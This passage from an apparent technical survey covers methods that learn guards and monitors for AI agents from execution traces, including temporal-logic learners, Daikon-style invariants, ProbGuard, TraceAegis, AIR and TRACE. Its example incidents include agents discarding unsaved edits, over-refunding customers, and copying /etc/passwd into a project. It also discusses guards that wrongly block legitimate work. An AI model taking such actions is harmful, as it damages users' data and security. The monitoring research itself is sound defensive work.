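Engineers usually know something about the rule that the traces don't show. ATLAS, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, lets them express this knowledge as constraints on the formula's structure, and also accepts goals such as making the formula as small as possible. For the two processes, Zhang and colleagues asked for a formula that begins with "always", has no other temporal operators and mentions the two critical sections (the parts of the program that use the shared resource) as often as possible. ATLAS returned G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means the processes are never in their critical sections at the same time.

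The same approach works on the lost notes if the engineer also adds a proposition, *unsaved*, which is true at a call if the call comes after an edit with no save in between. Suppose the engineer also requires the formula to be "always" followed by a formula without temporal operators, so that every possible answer is a safety property. The smallest separator of the original two runs is then G(unsaved → save), "whenever there are unsaved edits, the next call must be a save". This is still a bad rule, because it would block a second edit. If the engineer also requires the formula to mention *reset*, the smallest separators all mean G ¬(reset ∧ unsaved), which restates the since-rule. The two original traces are now enough, but only because the engineer supplied most of the rule by specifying that unsaved work matters and that the reset is the dangerous call.

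Writing constraints takes expertise, and Zhang and colleagues name expert specifiers and tool builders as the main users. Constraints can also slow the search. Kouteili and colleagues ran ATLAS on their 60 GR(1) systems, and it solved 33 without constraints but 22 when restricted to a simple GR(1) form. They attribute the drop to ATLAS applying the form as a filter on a general search, whereas GR1MINE builds the form into its search.

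### Asking a person about one more trace

Someone who can't write a formula may still know whether a particular run was acceptable. Roy and Huang use such judgments to choose between candidate formulas. Their program begins with ten labelled traces and collects every formula up to a given size that agrees with the labels. Unlike Bolt, it doesn't merge formulas just because they agree on the recorded traces. It takes the smallest formula as its current hypothesis, picks a rival, and searches for a trace on which the two disagree. A person labels that trace, and the program deletes every candidate that contradicts the label, including one of the two being compared. If the two formulas agree on all possible traces, the program drops the rival without requesting a label.

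For the until-rule and the since-rule, "save, edit, reset" is one such trace. A trace with one edit and nothing else would also work, because "until" requires an eventual save. A person may find this shorter trace easier to judge.

Roy and Huang tested the method five times on each of 36 known formulas of up to seven symbols. When the program compared the hypothesis with every remaining rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels, including the ten at the start, when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 in simulated environments, where it used only traces that could occur. A shortcut that compared only three rivals at a time, smallest first, succeeded in 40 of the 80 environment runs, because all three rivals were often equivalent to the hypothesis and the search stopped too early.

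About sixteen labels per rule is a small amount of work for an incident review, but real conditions would be harder than the experiment's. A program that knew the target and never made a mistake stood in for the person, and the size limit was always one symbol above the target's true size. Asking only about feasible traces also requires a model of what the agent's tools can do, which few engineers have for a real repository.

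The person can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints that narrowed the search cut the number of labels by 10% to 16%. When the program used incorrect hints to exclude candidates, success fell from 100 to 74 of 100 runs without an environment, and from 80 to 43 of 80 with one. When it used the same hints only to decide which rival candidates to compare first, it still found every target. A theory about the cause of an incident is a hint of this kind, so it is safer to use it to order the search than to exclude candidates.

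Random testing can miss wrong formulas. If a formula agrees with the correct label on m randomly drawn traces, its error rate on such traces is at most ln(1/δ)/m with confidence 1 − δ. For 60 traces and 95% confidence, that is 5%. In the simulated environments, 60 random tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, because the runs on which the formulas went wrong were rare. Harmful agent runs are usually rare too, so a wrong rule could easily pass a check on a random sample of ordinary logs.

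### Wrong labels and uncertain events

Exact learning treats every label as correct. One harmless run labelled "bad" can lead the program to a longer formula that makes an exception for it, or leave it with no answer if an identical sequence also appears in P. The usual remedy is to allow a few mistakes. Raha and colleagues define a formula's loss as the share of traces it misclassifies, and accept any formula whose loss is at most a chosen ε. They tested Scarlet with ε at 1%, 5% and 10%, and it was faster than an earlier method based on MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as many conditions as possible.

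This definition is dangerous when there is only one incident. With 99 harmless runs and one harmful run, the formula "true", which permits everything, has a loss of 1%. A learner with ε = 1% could return it and treat the incident as noise. An engineer would have to require the formula to reject the confirmed incident and allow errors only on the other traces.

Sometimes the label is right but the trace is wrong, for example because the log missed an edit that a person made in another program. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, replace each recorded trace with a group containing every trace that differs from it in at most k true-or-false values. The formula must fit at least one trace in each group. In their tests with uncertain traces, this recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did.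 But even a small k can be too permissive for short traces. With three propositions, "edit, reset" contains only six values, and changing one of them can turn the reset into a step where all three are false. A formula that rejects this altered trace doesn't have to reject the actual incident. The method also never inserts events, so it could not restore the missing edit as a separate step.

### Risk scores instead of formulas

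Other researchers have given up the exact formula and learn how likely a run is to go wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe each moment of a run by a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". From recorded runs they count how often each combination, or state, follows each other one. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

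(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could possibly follow i. The added 1 keeps a possible move from getting probability zero just because nobody has seen it yet. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, the monitor calculates the chance of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if it falls below a threshold θ.

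Suppose a log contains 50 moves out of the state "unsaved edits exist", which has four possible next states, and one of those moves is a hard reset. The corrected estimate for a reset is (1 + 1)/(50 + 4), or about 3.7%, compared with 2% from the raw count. With so few cases, the correction affects the estimate nearly as much as the incident itself does.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the monitor responded to risk by adding a warning to the agent's prompt, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.4%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6% but left more tasks unfinished. They also tried the method on a driving simulator, whose software doesn't use a language model, with only 30 traces per scenario. In one collision scenario, the warning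 came 0.34 seconds ahead with the threshold θ set to 0.3 and 23.87 seconds ahead with it set to 0.7. The threshold, which the traces do not determine, can therefore decide whether a warning is useful. The developers acknowledge that 30 traces are far fewer than the method's statistical guarantee requires.

ProbGuard learns how the agent behaves, but experts still have to define which states are unsafe. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needs less from experts, because its monitor learns from runs labeled only as successes or failures. It converts each step into a record of the action, its arguments and its result, and sorts the records into 16 or 32 learned event types. A small neural network then reads the sequence of types and estimates the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. The researchers used successful runs to set the alarm threshold, aiming for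 alarms on no more than 10% of them. On four agent benchmarks, the monitor raised an alarm in 56% to 93% of failed runs on average. It ranked risky moments above safe ones better than the earlier monitoring methods it was compared with, and better than a language model that judged the run step by step. A similar network that read the records directly, without the event types, scored 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher still.

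Huang and colleagues also build a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions, from the same event types. It had between 5 and 32 states on average and scored about 91% as high as the network at ranking risk. An engineer can follow a failed run through the diagram and see where it diverged from a successful one.

These monitors can raise an alarm before the harmful call, and they are less affected by a few wrong labels than an exact learner is. But they don't give a clear reason for a decision. An agent can work out what to do next from "There is an edit that you have not saved", but not from a risk of 0.9. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that the harmful call will never run. A target of 10% false alarms may be fine for flagging runs to a person, but it is high for a guard that blocks calls. PrefixGuard also predicts task failure rather than harm, and its developers have not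 measured how well it works on new tasks or agents.

The two approaches can work together. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Huang and colleagues added a handwritten rule that the agent must read something between any two changes. One state of the automaton had an estimated failure risk of 13.8%. The rule split the runs in that state into those that were complying, with a risk of 9.8%, and those that had already broken the rule, with a risk of 30.8%. They then wrote five LTLf rules from the shop's policies, such as sending a refund only to the original payment method or the owner's gift card, and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. If an engineer had put every successful run in P, those 21 would have been labelled good behaviour, and an exact learner would have had to return a formula that permits them.

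## Inferring invariants from normal runs

A formula learner needs labelled failures, and most teams have very few. They usually have many successful runs, so another family of methods starts from those. A program searches them for invariants, which are conditions that held at a given point in every observed run. The engineer then keeps the invariants that the incident broke.

### How Daikon works

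Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe the best-known tool of this kind. Daikon works in four steps:

1. It records the values of variables at chosen program points, normally the start and end of each function.
2. It fills in a library of templates with those variables. The templates include "x is always a", "x is never zero", "x lies between a and b" and "y is a linear function of x". The recorded values supply the constants.
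3. It deletes every candidate that even one observation contradicts.
4. It estimates how easily each surviving candidate could have held by chance, and reports only those for which chance is an unlikely explanation.

The candidate "x is never zero" shows how the last step works. Suppose x takes whole-number values from a range of size r that includes 0, and every value in the range is equally likely. One observation then misses 0 with probability 1 − 1/r, and v independent observations all miss it with probability

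(1 − 1/r)ᵛ

*Negative invariant example*, a lecture slide from the University of Washington, gives this formula. The detector reports the invariant if the result is below a limit the user sets. With a limit of 1%, it needs 44 observations for a range of 10 but 4,603 for a range of 1,000, because a variable with so many possible values could easily go a long time without being zero.

The formula assumes that the observations are independent. When an agent retries the same failed call ten times, the ten logged values add almost no evidence.

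Daikon also has to remove candidate invariants that are true but useless. According to the dissertation *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants*, it must not report properties that relate unrelated variables or follow from other properties.

### Refunds and file paths

For an agent, the natural program points are its tool calls. A guard can use only conditions on values available before the call, such as the arguments and the current state of an order.

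Suppose a shop's agent has made four correct refunds, and then refunds 90 on an order of 60:

| Refund | Amount | Order total | Days since order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 6 |
| 4 | 30 | 80 | 12 |
| incident | 90 | 60 | 4 |

The templates produce these candidates, among others:

| Candidate | After four correct refunds | Does the incident break it? |
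|---|---|---|
| amount = order total | deleted by refund 2 | – |
| amount ≤ order total | survives | yes |
| amount ≤ 45 | survives | yes |
| days since order ≤ 12 | survives | no |
| amount > days since order | survives | no |

The last candidate compares money with days, so a check for unrelated variables would remove it. Comparing the remaining candidates with the incident removes the limit of 12 days. That leaves two candidates, and only "amount ≤ order total" is the rule the shop wants. The limit of 45 is an accidental invariant, a condition that held only because of which runs were in the log. A guard that enforced it would block a correct refund of 70 on an order of 120.

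Four calls would be too few for a strict chance test, but a longer log would not necessarily remove the false limit. If the shop sold only cheap items that month, hundreds of refunds could stay below 45. The test can show whether a pattern is a coincidence within the sample, but not whether next month's orders will look the same.

The correct rule also allows duplicate refunds. On an order of 60, two refunds of 60 both satisfy it, although together they pay the customer twice. Templates can relate only recorded variables, so to catch this, the engineer has to record the sum already refunded on the order and require that this sum plus the new amount not exceed the order total.

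File paths raise similar problems. Suppose an agent has written only to `/work/shop/src/`. A guard that requires the strictest matching prefix would limit writes to that folder and block the agent's first test file in `/work/shop/tests/`. After one successful run that writes to `/work/shop/tests/`, the common prefix becomes `/work/shop/`, the intended workspace. The guard must also resolve each path before comparing it, because `/work/shop/../../etc/hosts` starts with the allowed prefix but resolves to `/etc/hosts`, outside the workspace.

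*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learned such limits for two agent applications, one for research and one for computer support. It used 60 normal runs of each to derive text patterns for arguments, numeric ranges and permitted sequences of tools. One policy let a research agent read only `.txt` files in folders named "Cars" and "AI", and only between 07:33 and 20:25. The paper describes these hours as the normal working day. They may well be, but reading a file at 20:30 does no more harm than reading it at 20:20, and the folder names only reflect the topics of the recorded runs.

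The system caught 18 of 20 deliberately misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 normal ones. Four of the eight exceeded limits such as input length or processing time, even though the test allowed up to twice the learned value. The other four used tools in an order that did not appear in the 60 runs. The researchers had generated all the normal inputs by varying the same parameters, so the system would probably reject normal inputs from real users more often.

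A small sample can also make a learned rule too loose. AgentGuardian has a language model merge draft text patterns into general ones. For one file-writing tool, the pattern learned from 10 runs accepted any text, while the pattern from 60 runs was much stricter. In Daikon, by contrast, more runs can only loosen the rules, by deleting a candidate or widening a range.

### Letting a language model propose the candidates

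Daikon's templates don't take into account what a program is for. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces them with a language model. Its tool, Oca, works on Java programs. For the start and end of each function, GPT-4.1 mini reads the code and a description of its surroundings, and proposes up to five conditions. Oca inserts these into the program and runs the project's existing tests. It reports a condition if the tests evaluated it at least once and it was never false.

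For one function that converts values between types, Oca found the rule "if the value already has a suitable type, return it unchanged", while Daikon reported only that the function does not change one field. Across 11 projects, an average of 28% of Oca's invariants called a project-specific function, which no Daikon template can do. For a shop's agent, a comparable invariant might call the shop's own function for checking whether an order is eligible for a refund.

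Model-written candidates were also less likely to be accidental. Two reviewers judged 50 invariants from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them, and a third person settled disagreements. They found that 38 of Daikon's 50 (76%) held only because the tests were incomplete, compared with 9 of Oca's 50 (18%). Daikon had to use sampled traces for three of the six projects, which can let false invariants survive, so the gap may be smaller with full traces. The likely reason for the gap is that the model proposes conditions suggested by the code, while a template produces every comparison that fits the variables.

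Arvan and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely matches the procedure for an agent incident. For each of 25 real bugs, they inferred invariants from tests that did not reveal the bug. They kept the invariants that the bug-revealing tests broke and discarded any that also failed on the repaired program. At least one invariant remained for 9 bugs with Oca and for 4 with Daikon. In one case, both tools had inferred that a sum of squared errors is never negative, but a rounding error made it about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵.

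Five of Oca's nine successes came from a single project, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Oca found no usable invariant for 16 of the 25 bugs, which matters more for incident work. Normal runs often don't contain the condition that a failure breaks.

Across the 11 projects, the new method took 566 minutes and 27 GB of disk space, plus about $55 for the model, while Daikon took 2,817 minutes and 827 GB. However, a condition that can call any function can also change the program's state. Oca checks for this by seeing whether tests start to fail once the conditions are added, and then narrows down which condition is responsible. A guard has the same problem if its condition looks up an order through a tool that can also modify orders. An agent's log also gives the model less information than source code does, so an engineer would have to supply tool descriptions and company policies.

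### Evidence from fault localization

*SemLoc* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared the two sources of conditions on fault localization, the task of finding the line of code that causes a known failure, using 809 real bugs in Python functions. Four language models wrote constraints after reading each function and its passing and failing tests. Daikon inferred invariants from the passing tests. The same program then ran both sets of conditions and ranked lines by how closely their violations matched the failing tests.

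| Source of conditions | Conditions per program | Faulty line ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Daikon | 78.0 | 3.8% |
| Language models | 3.4 | 32.2% |

In 451 of the 809 programs, the failing tests broke none of Daikon's invariants. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between Daikon and the language model to their different inputs. Daikon learns only from passing runs, so its invariants can describe only what those runs had in common. The language model also receives the failing tests, and its invariants can describe the result the programmer intended.

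Their example is a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities. It should subtract the largest number from every entry, but a bug makes it add that number instead. Small inputs still give the right answer, so tests that use them pass. The shifted numbers in those tests are all zero or higher, so a detector could infer that they are never negative, when in the correct program they are never positive. Agents can have similar bad habits that look harmless. If an agent always resets a repository without checking for unsaved edits, most of its runs will do no damage, and nothing in them will suggest that a check is needed.

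The language models have two advantages in this comparison because they can interpret code and have the failing tests. Even without failing tests, Oca's model did better than Daikon on the 25 bugs, which suggests that examples of failure explain only part of the difference.

These results come from debugging and don't show that model-written constraints would make good guards. A constraint can be wrong and still point to the faulty line. In one function, the correct code rounds half of a number down, but the buggy code doesn't round. A model wrote a constraint that forbade the buggy expression's exact value. The constraint drew attention to the faulty line, but it also fails on the repaired program for every even number, because half of an even number needs no rounding. Of all the constraints that failing tests broke, 51.9% were false on the repaired program. A false constraint wastes a little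 of a developer's time during debugging, but enforcing it as a guard would block correct work.

### Systems that learn how an agent normally behaves

*OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) learns prerequisites for actions from expert demonstrations in simulated environments. Its main test, ScienceWorld, has 30 types of text-based science task, such as boiling a substance or building a circuit. OntoGuard stores its rules in an ontology, a structured description of objects, actions and the relations between them. Some rules concern objects, such as not picking up a seed that doesn't exist yet, and others concern order, such as not opening a beehive before the plants have flowered.

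To find the order rules, the system looks at the five actions before each occurrence of a target action α in the demonstrations. It scores a possible prerequisite β as follows:

P(β | α) = (occurrences of β in those windows) / (all actions in those windows)

If the score exceeds a threshold, β becomes a prerequisite of α. The score measures how common an action is, not whether it is necessary. Suppose each of ten demonstrations has five actions followed by a hard reset. If every demonstration contains one save, saving scores 10/50, or 20%. If half of them contain three file reads each, reading scores 15/50, or 30%. Reading looks like the stronger prerequisite, although half of the experts reset without reading a file. Daikon would discard the invariant that a read always precedes a reset as soon as one demonstration contradicted it.

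At run time, OntoGuard checks whether each prerequisite appears anywhere in the agent's history. For a reset, it requires only that the agent saved at some earlier point, which in the lost-notes example did not protect edits made after that save. If a check fails, OntoGuard blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can propose another.

On ScienceWorld, OntoGuard scored 89.56 out of 100, compared with 85.91 for the best earlier method. A separate test of the guard itself used 200 valid actions from expert runs and 200 invalid ones from another agent's failures. Of the actions the guard approved, 98.5% were valid, but it blocked about 15% of the valid actions. GPT-4 without the learned rules blocked 6% of the valid actions, but 76.5% of the actions it approved were valid.

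The blocked actions included shortcuts that no expert had demonstrated. In a task on electrical conductivity, where several ways of wiring a circuit work, agents succeeded in 88% of runs without these rules and 78% with OntoGuard. Liu, Ren and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the demonstrations, which probably covered only the standard wiring.

*TraceAegis* learns from the tool calls that pass through a gateway between an agent and its tools. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested it on simulated agents for clinic visits and company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The clinic agent reads a patient's symptoms, finds the right departments and fetches their checklists. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs two checklists, which the agent can fetch in either order. TraceAegis uses the logs to infer which steps must happen in order and which can be swapped,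 then splits each run into short units, such as "read symptoms, find department, fetch the orthopaedics checklist". A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs. A new run raises an alarm if it contains an unfamiliar unit or if its conditions don't match, for example when the agent picks psychiatry for back pain.

With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis detected 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs. The published precision and accuracy imply that about 10 of roughly 300 normal runs raised false alarms. The same calculation gives about 23 false alarms with GPT-OSS-120B and about 108 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. Whether the method is usable can therefore depend on the model. Both simulated agents also follow a fixed workflow, whereas a coding agent's normal runs vary much more.

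In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs in which testers had disturbed the sequence of calls. All 140 runs were attacks, so the result doesn't show how often the system would have interrupted ordinary work there.

### Rare but legitimate actions

All these methods have trouble with legitimate but uncommon actions, such as restoring a backup after a disk failure or closing the accounts at the end of the year. An action may be missing from the log because it is forbidden or because the occasion for it didn't come up. An action that belongs in one of every 200 runs is absent from a sample of 60 with probability (1 − 1/200)⁶⁰, or about 74%, by the same formula as for "x is never zero". If an agent has twenty such actions, a policy learned from 60 runs will probably lack examples of about fifteen.

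Learning can discard even a recorded action. To summarise conditions, TraceAegis prompts a model to keep those found in most cases and "remove outliers or irrelevant terms". Abaev and colleagues likewise suggest excluding rare inputs, either with a minimum frequency or after a manual review. This is reasonable because their method assumes that every training run was harmless, and a rare input may be a sign that one wasn't.

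Daikon makes the opposite choice and deletes a candidate rule after a single run that violates it. This protects rare actions, but one bad run can also remove a good rule. Some successful runs in the customer-service benchmark described earlier violated shop policies. If one of them had sent a refund to the wrong account, Daikon would have dropped the rule that refunds go back to the original payment method. An engineer therefore has to review rare runs individually, because their frequency does not show which were legitimate.

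Liu, Ren and colleagues argue that a false block adds only one replanning step, while an irreversible mistake can do much more harm. That is reasonable when the agent has another way to finish the task, but replanning can't help when the blocked action, such as restoring the backup, is the only one that works.

Their rules also stay fixed after training, which they name as a limitation. *SecureGARD* (2026) describes a related guard that revises its ontology offline, using failure traces with irrelevant evidence filtered out. Revisions can change how actions depend on one another, but they cannot add to the actions the agent is authorised to take. This prevents a misleading trace from giving the agent new powers, but it also means that revisions cannot add a rare but necessary action missing from the original set.

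## Having a language model write the rule after an incident

Formula learners and invariant detectors need sets of traces, but an engineer often has only one incident. A language model can draft a rule from one incident because, unlike a formula learner, it has been trained on data about files, commands, refunds and much else. The engineer gives the model the trace, the diagnosis and a description of the agent's tools, and asks for a rule that would have blocked the harmful call and will block similar ones. The diagnosis has to come first because a model that looks for the failure itself may invent one, as the castling experiment showed. Even with a correct diagnosis, the model has to decide how broadly the rule should apply, and one incident provides little evidence for that decision.

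### Three forms of rule

| Form | A version for the lost notes | Who interprets it at run time | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in ordinary language | "The plan discards changes that the user may still want" | A language model | The model may misread the plan, or judge two identical cases differently |
| Executable code | A script that looks for uncommitted changes before a hard reset and blocks the reset if it finds any | The computer | The code may test for something other than what the rule means |
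| Filled-in template | "No *reset* while an *edit* has no later *save*" | A fixed program that engineers wrote and tested beforehand | No template may fit the rule, or the model may fill in the wrong event |

Only the condition written in ordinary language can easily allow for a user who wants the edits discarded, but it requires a model call every time it applies.

Code gives the same answer each time, and an engineer can read it before it is used. It can also examine the disk, so it would detect edits a person made outside the agent's tools, which the temporal-logic rule misses. But it can contain subtle mistakes. For example, a model might write a script that blocks the reset if `git status --porcelain` prints anything. That command also lists untracked files, which a hard reset normally leaves alone, so the script would block harmless resets in any folder with an untracked file.

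The system MetaAct uses templates, which limit the model to choosing a pattern and filling in its blanks. This prevents many coding errors but does not help the model choose the right scope for the rule.

### How AIR turns an incident into a guard

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, follow the whole path from a harmful action to a guard against it. AIR stands for "Agent Incident Response". Its incident rules have three parts, and all but the first are in ordinary language. The *trigger* names a tool, the *check* describes what counts as an incident, and *remediate* describes what to do about it. A run then goes as follows:

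1. The agent plans a step, calls a tool and receives the result.
2. AIR selects the incident rules whose trigger names that tool.
3. The agent inspects its environment and judges whether any of the checks is now true.
4. If one is, the agent carries out the *remediate* part. This covers containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and recovery, which restores a safe state. AIR then ends the task.
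5. AIR passes the plan, the call, the state of the environment and the check to the agent, which writes a guard.
6. In later tasks, AIR compares each new plan with the guards before any tool runs, and blocks the step if a guard's condition is true.

In Xiao and colleagues' example, a user tells a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the system's configuration. The agent copies `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the computer's user accounts, into a temporary folder inside the project. The two rules look like this:

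| Part | Incident rule, checked after the step | Guard, checked before later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | `python_repl`, the tool that runs Python code | `python_repl` |
| Check | "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory" | "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders" |
| Response | Delete the copy and look for other exposed files | Block the step |

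The guard replaces the incident rule's "sensitive file" with "files from system directories", so its scope is different. Xiao and colleagues point out that the agent can still copy ordinary project files. But the guard would stop it from copying a harmless system file, such as a table of time zones, and would let it copy a private key from the user's home folder.

The guard also checks only the plan, not the code, so a plan to "collect configuration information" might pass even if the code that follows copies the file. Since the agent judges its own plans, a misunderstanding that produced a bad plan can also lead it to approve that plan.

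AIR can write guards only for incidents it detects, and in the main tests the researchers wrote the incident rules by hand from the benchmarks' risk categories. AIR would not write a guard for a harm that nobody had described, so someone still has to review incidents.

Written recovery instructions helped. When Xiao and colleagues removed the *remediate* part and left the agent to work out a response, successful recoveries fell from 92.3% to 81.0% for an agent in a simulated household and from 97.7% to 76.6% for one that operates a web browser. Many of the coding incidents, such as deleting a file, had no remedy, so the guard is the only benefit for those.

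### Three rounds on the same tasks

To test whether the guards prevent further incidents, Xiao and colleagues sampled risky tasks for three agents, all running on GPT-5, and ran the tasks three times. The first round began without guards. AIR kept the guards it wrote and could add to or refine them after each new incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guards at the end |
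|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Embodied (simulated household) | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Computer use (web browser) | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine guards prevented all 54 coding incidents, so most guards must cover more than one incident. But each round repeated the same tasks, so the guards faced the same failures they came from. The tasks also closely resemble one another. In the full coding benchmark, one incident rule was enough for all 30 tasks in a category. The experiment is good evidence that AIR stops a known failure from recurring, but weak evidence that it stops new variants. The AgentGuard coding study addresses new variants more directly.

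The guards might also have stopped legitimate work, and the published tests do not settle whether they did. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, and AIR raised no false alarm in either set. The household tasks were well chosen because each closely resembled a dangerous one, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. However, the researchers counted tasks "mistakenly flagged as incidents", and the handwritten incident rules do that flagging. They do not report how many safe plans the model-written guards blocked, and they report no safe tasks for the coding agent. A guard that blocked every plan involving a microwave would prevent every microwave fire, but the safe plans it blocked would not appear in this count. The browser result is weaker evidence still, because the agent failed 27 of the 35 tasks for unrelated reasons and may often have stopped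 before it reached anything that could raise an alarm.

On these safe tasks, AIR increased the household agent's time from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds and the browser agent's from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds, about 1.4 times as long in both cases. Writing a guard took 36 to 94 seconds on average, but this happens only after an incident. Xiao and colleagues suggest saving time with a quick filter, such as running a check only when the agent's code contains a risky command like `os.remove`.

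They also tested whether GPT-5 could write the incident rules itself, without anyone correcting its output. It received a description of the agent and its tools, three handwritten rules to imitate, and sample risky tasks from the benchmark.

| Agent | Incidents detected with handwritten rules | With model-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 96% | 85% |
| Embodied | 100% | 96% |
| Computer use | 94% | 89% |

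Some of the model's rules were too specific, such as a check for "put metal fork in microwave", which misses every other dangerous object. Others were too abstract, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which also applies to microwaving a potato. The model also proposed remedies that nobody could carry out, such as restoring a file when no copy existed. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a person should review and correct model-written rules. Their finding concerns incident rules, but the same model also wrote the guards from examples, so some guards are probably too narrow or too broad as well.

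### Rules that a model keeps revising

AIR had its final number of guards by the second round, while the system in *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) revises its rules every time a similar action comes up. It stores short safety checks, written in ordinary language, under the action they apply to. One copy of a model, the "Analyzer", retrieves the checks for similar past actions, then rewrites them, merges duplicates or adds new ones. A second copy, the "Executor", deletes checks that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate actions, and applies the rest, either by reasoning or by calling a tool. For example, before an agent moves a file, a check can call a tool to see whether the move would overwrite a file of the same name at the destination.

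AGrail bases its checks on three general goals (keeping information intact, confidential and available) and on any rules the operator supplies, so it can guard against harm that has not happened yet. But without an incident, it has no confirmed failure to test a check against, and it relies on the Executor's judgment to remove bad checks.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, AGrail allowed 95.6% of harmless actions on a benchmark of operating-system tasks. The same model without AGrail, prompted with a description of the risks, allowed 50.0%. Attacks in which an action is harmful only because of the state of the system succeeded 5% of the time with AGrail and 20% without it.

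The stored checks account for only part of AGrail's performance. In tests on web tasks, Luo and colleagues built up a memory on some tasks, froze it and measured accuracy on others:

| Model and test tasks | No memory | Frozen memory | Memory that keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, familiar websites | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new kinds of website | 89.7% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
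| GPT-4o-mini, familiar websites | 67.9% | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, new kinds of website | 65.9% | 68.0% | 77.8% |

The frozen checks raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gained much more from continuing to revise them, but its accuracy then depended on task order, with a spread of about 8 points around an average of 73%. A rule set that depends on the order of events is hard to review because it may change after an engineer approves it.

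*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) criticises AGrail's checklist for coping badly when similar cases need opposite decisions and for ignoring how much evidence supports a check. In LiSA's own system, a model turns each mistake that users report into a broad policy in ordinary language. Where similar reports disagree, the system adds narrower rules for each side. For example, coworkers may share information to coordinate routine work, but they may not share a client's insurance details without a clear need. The unwanted and requested resets in the lost-notes example are also similar cases that need opposite decisions. In the paper's tests, the narrow rules contributed more to the improvement than the broad ones did.

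LiSA also holds back a broad policy until enough evidence supports it. If s reports support a policy and c contradict it, LiSA defines its confidence as

Conf = the δ-quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The Beta distribution describes how reliable the policy could plausibly be, given those reports and no earlier opinion. Its δ-quantile is a cautious estimate because the probability that the true reliability is lower is only δ. When no report contradicts the policy, the formula reduces to δ^(1/(s+1)). With δ set to 5%, one supporting report gives a confidence of 0.22, ten give 0.76, and it takes 28 to reach 0.90.

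By this standard, a rule drawn from one incident deserves very little trust, although it has been right every time so far. AIR enforces such a rule immediately. Waiting for 28 reports makes sense for a workplace privacy question, but not for database deletions. LiSA has separate thresholds for policies that refuse an action and policies that permit one, so an operator can let refusals take effect on less evidence.

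### Compiling a user's corrections into code

AIR, AGrail and LiSA leave the final decision to a model, whereas TRACE turns a correction into a program. *Getting Better at Working With You* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE for coding agents that repeat a mistake after the user has corrected it. A model, Gemma 4 31B, reads every user message and looks for corrections. When it finds one, it writes a rule covering a single point and a condition for when the rule applies. It then compares the rule with existing ones and decides whether to add it, split it, use it to update or replace an old rule, or just record it as more evidence for an existing one. Finally, it writes a check, which must pass a few test cases and a replay of the original mistake before TRACE installs it.

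One of their own examples shows how a rule's meaning can change when it is turned into a check. A user complained that the agent had left another numbered log file behind and reminded it to clean these up before the project closed. The model wrote the rule "clean log files when a sub-project concludes". It then produced a hook that uses four text patterns to block shell commands that mention files with names like `run_log_1234.log`. The hook forbids the agent to create such files but doesn't check whether any remain when the sub-project ends. The patterns also match `cat report_2025.md`, which only displays a document, and they miss `touch debug.log`, which creates a log file without a number. Replaying the original mistake would not reveal these problems, because the hook does block the original command.

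TellOnce, a later version of the system, tests checks more thoroughly. The model writes three to nine cases for each check, including some that break the rule, some that comply with it and at least one that the rule doesn't cover. A separate reviewer labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and TellOnce rejects the check if any label differs. If no check passes after three attempts, the rule stays in the prompt as advice, provided its meaning is clear.

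Zhou and colleagues first tested enforcement on 19 tasks from one researcher's working sessions. Across six models, agents satisfied 55.0% of the applicable checks when the prompt contained all the rules and 70.1% when TRACE enforced them. They then ran larger tests with simulated users. On coding tasks called ClawArena, agents without memory broke the tested preferences every time, while agents with TRACE broke them in 37.6% of cases in familiar scenarios and 2.0% in unfamiliar ones.

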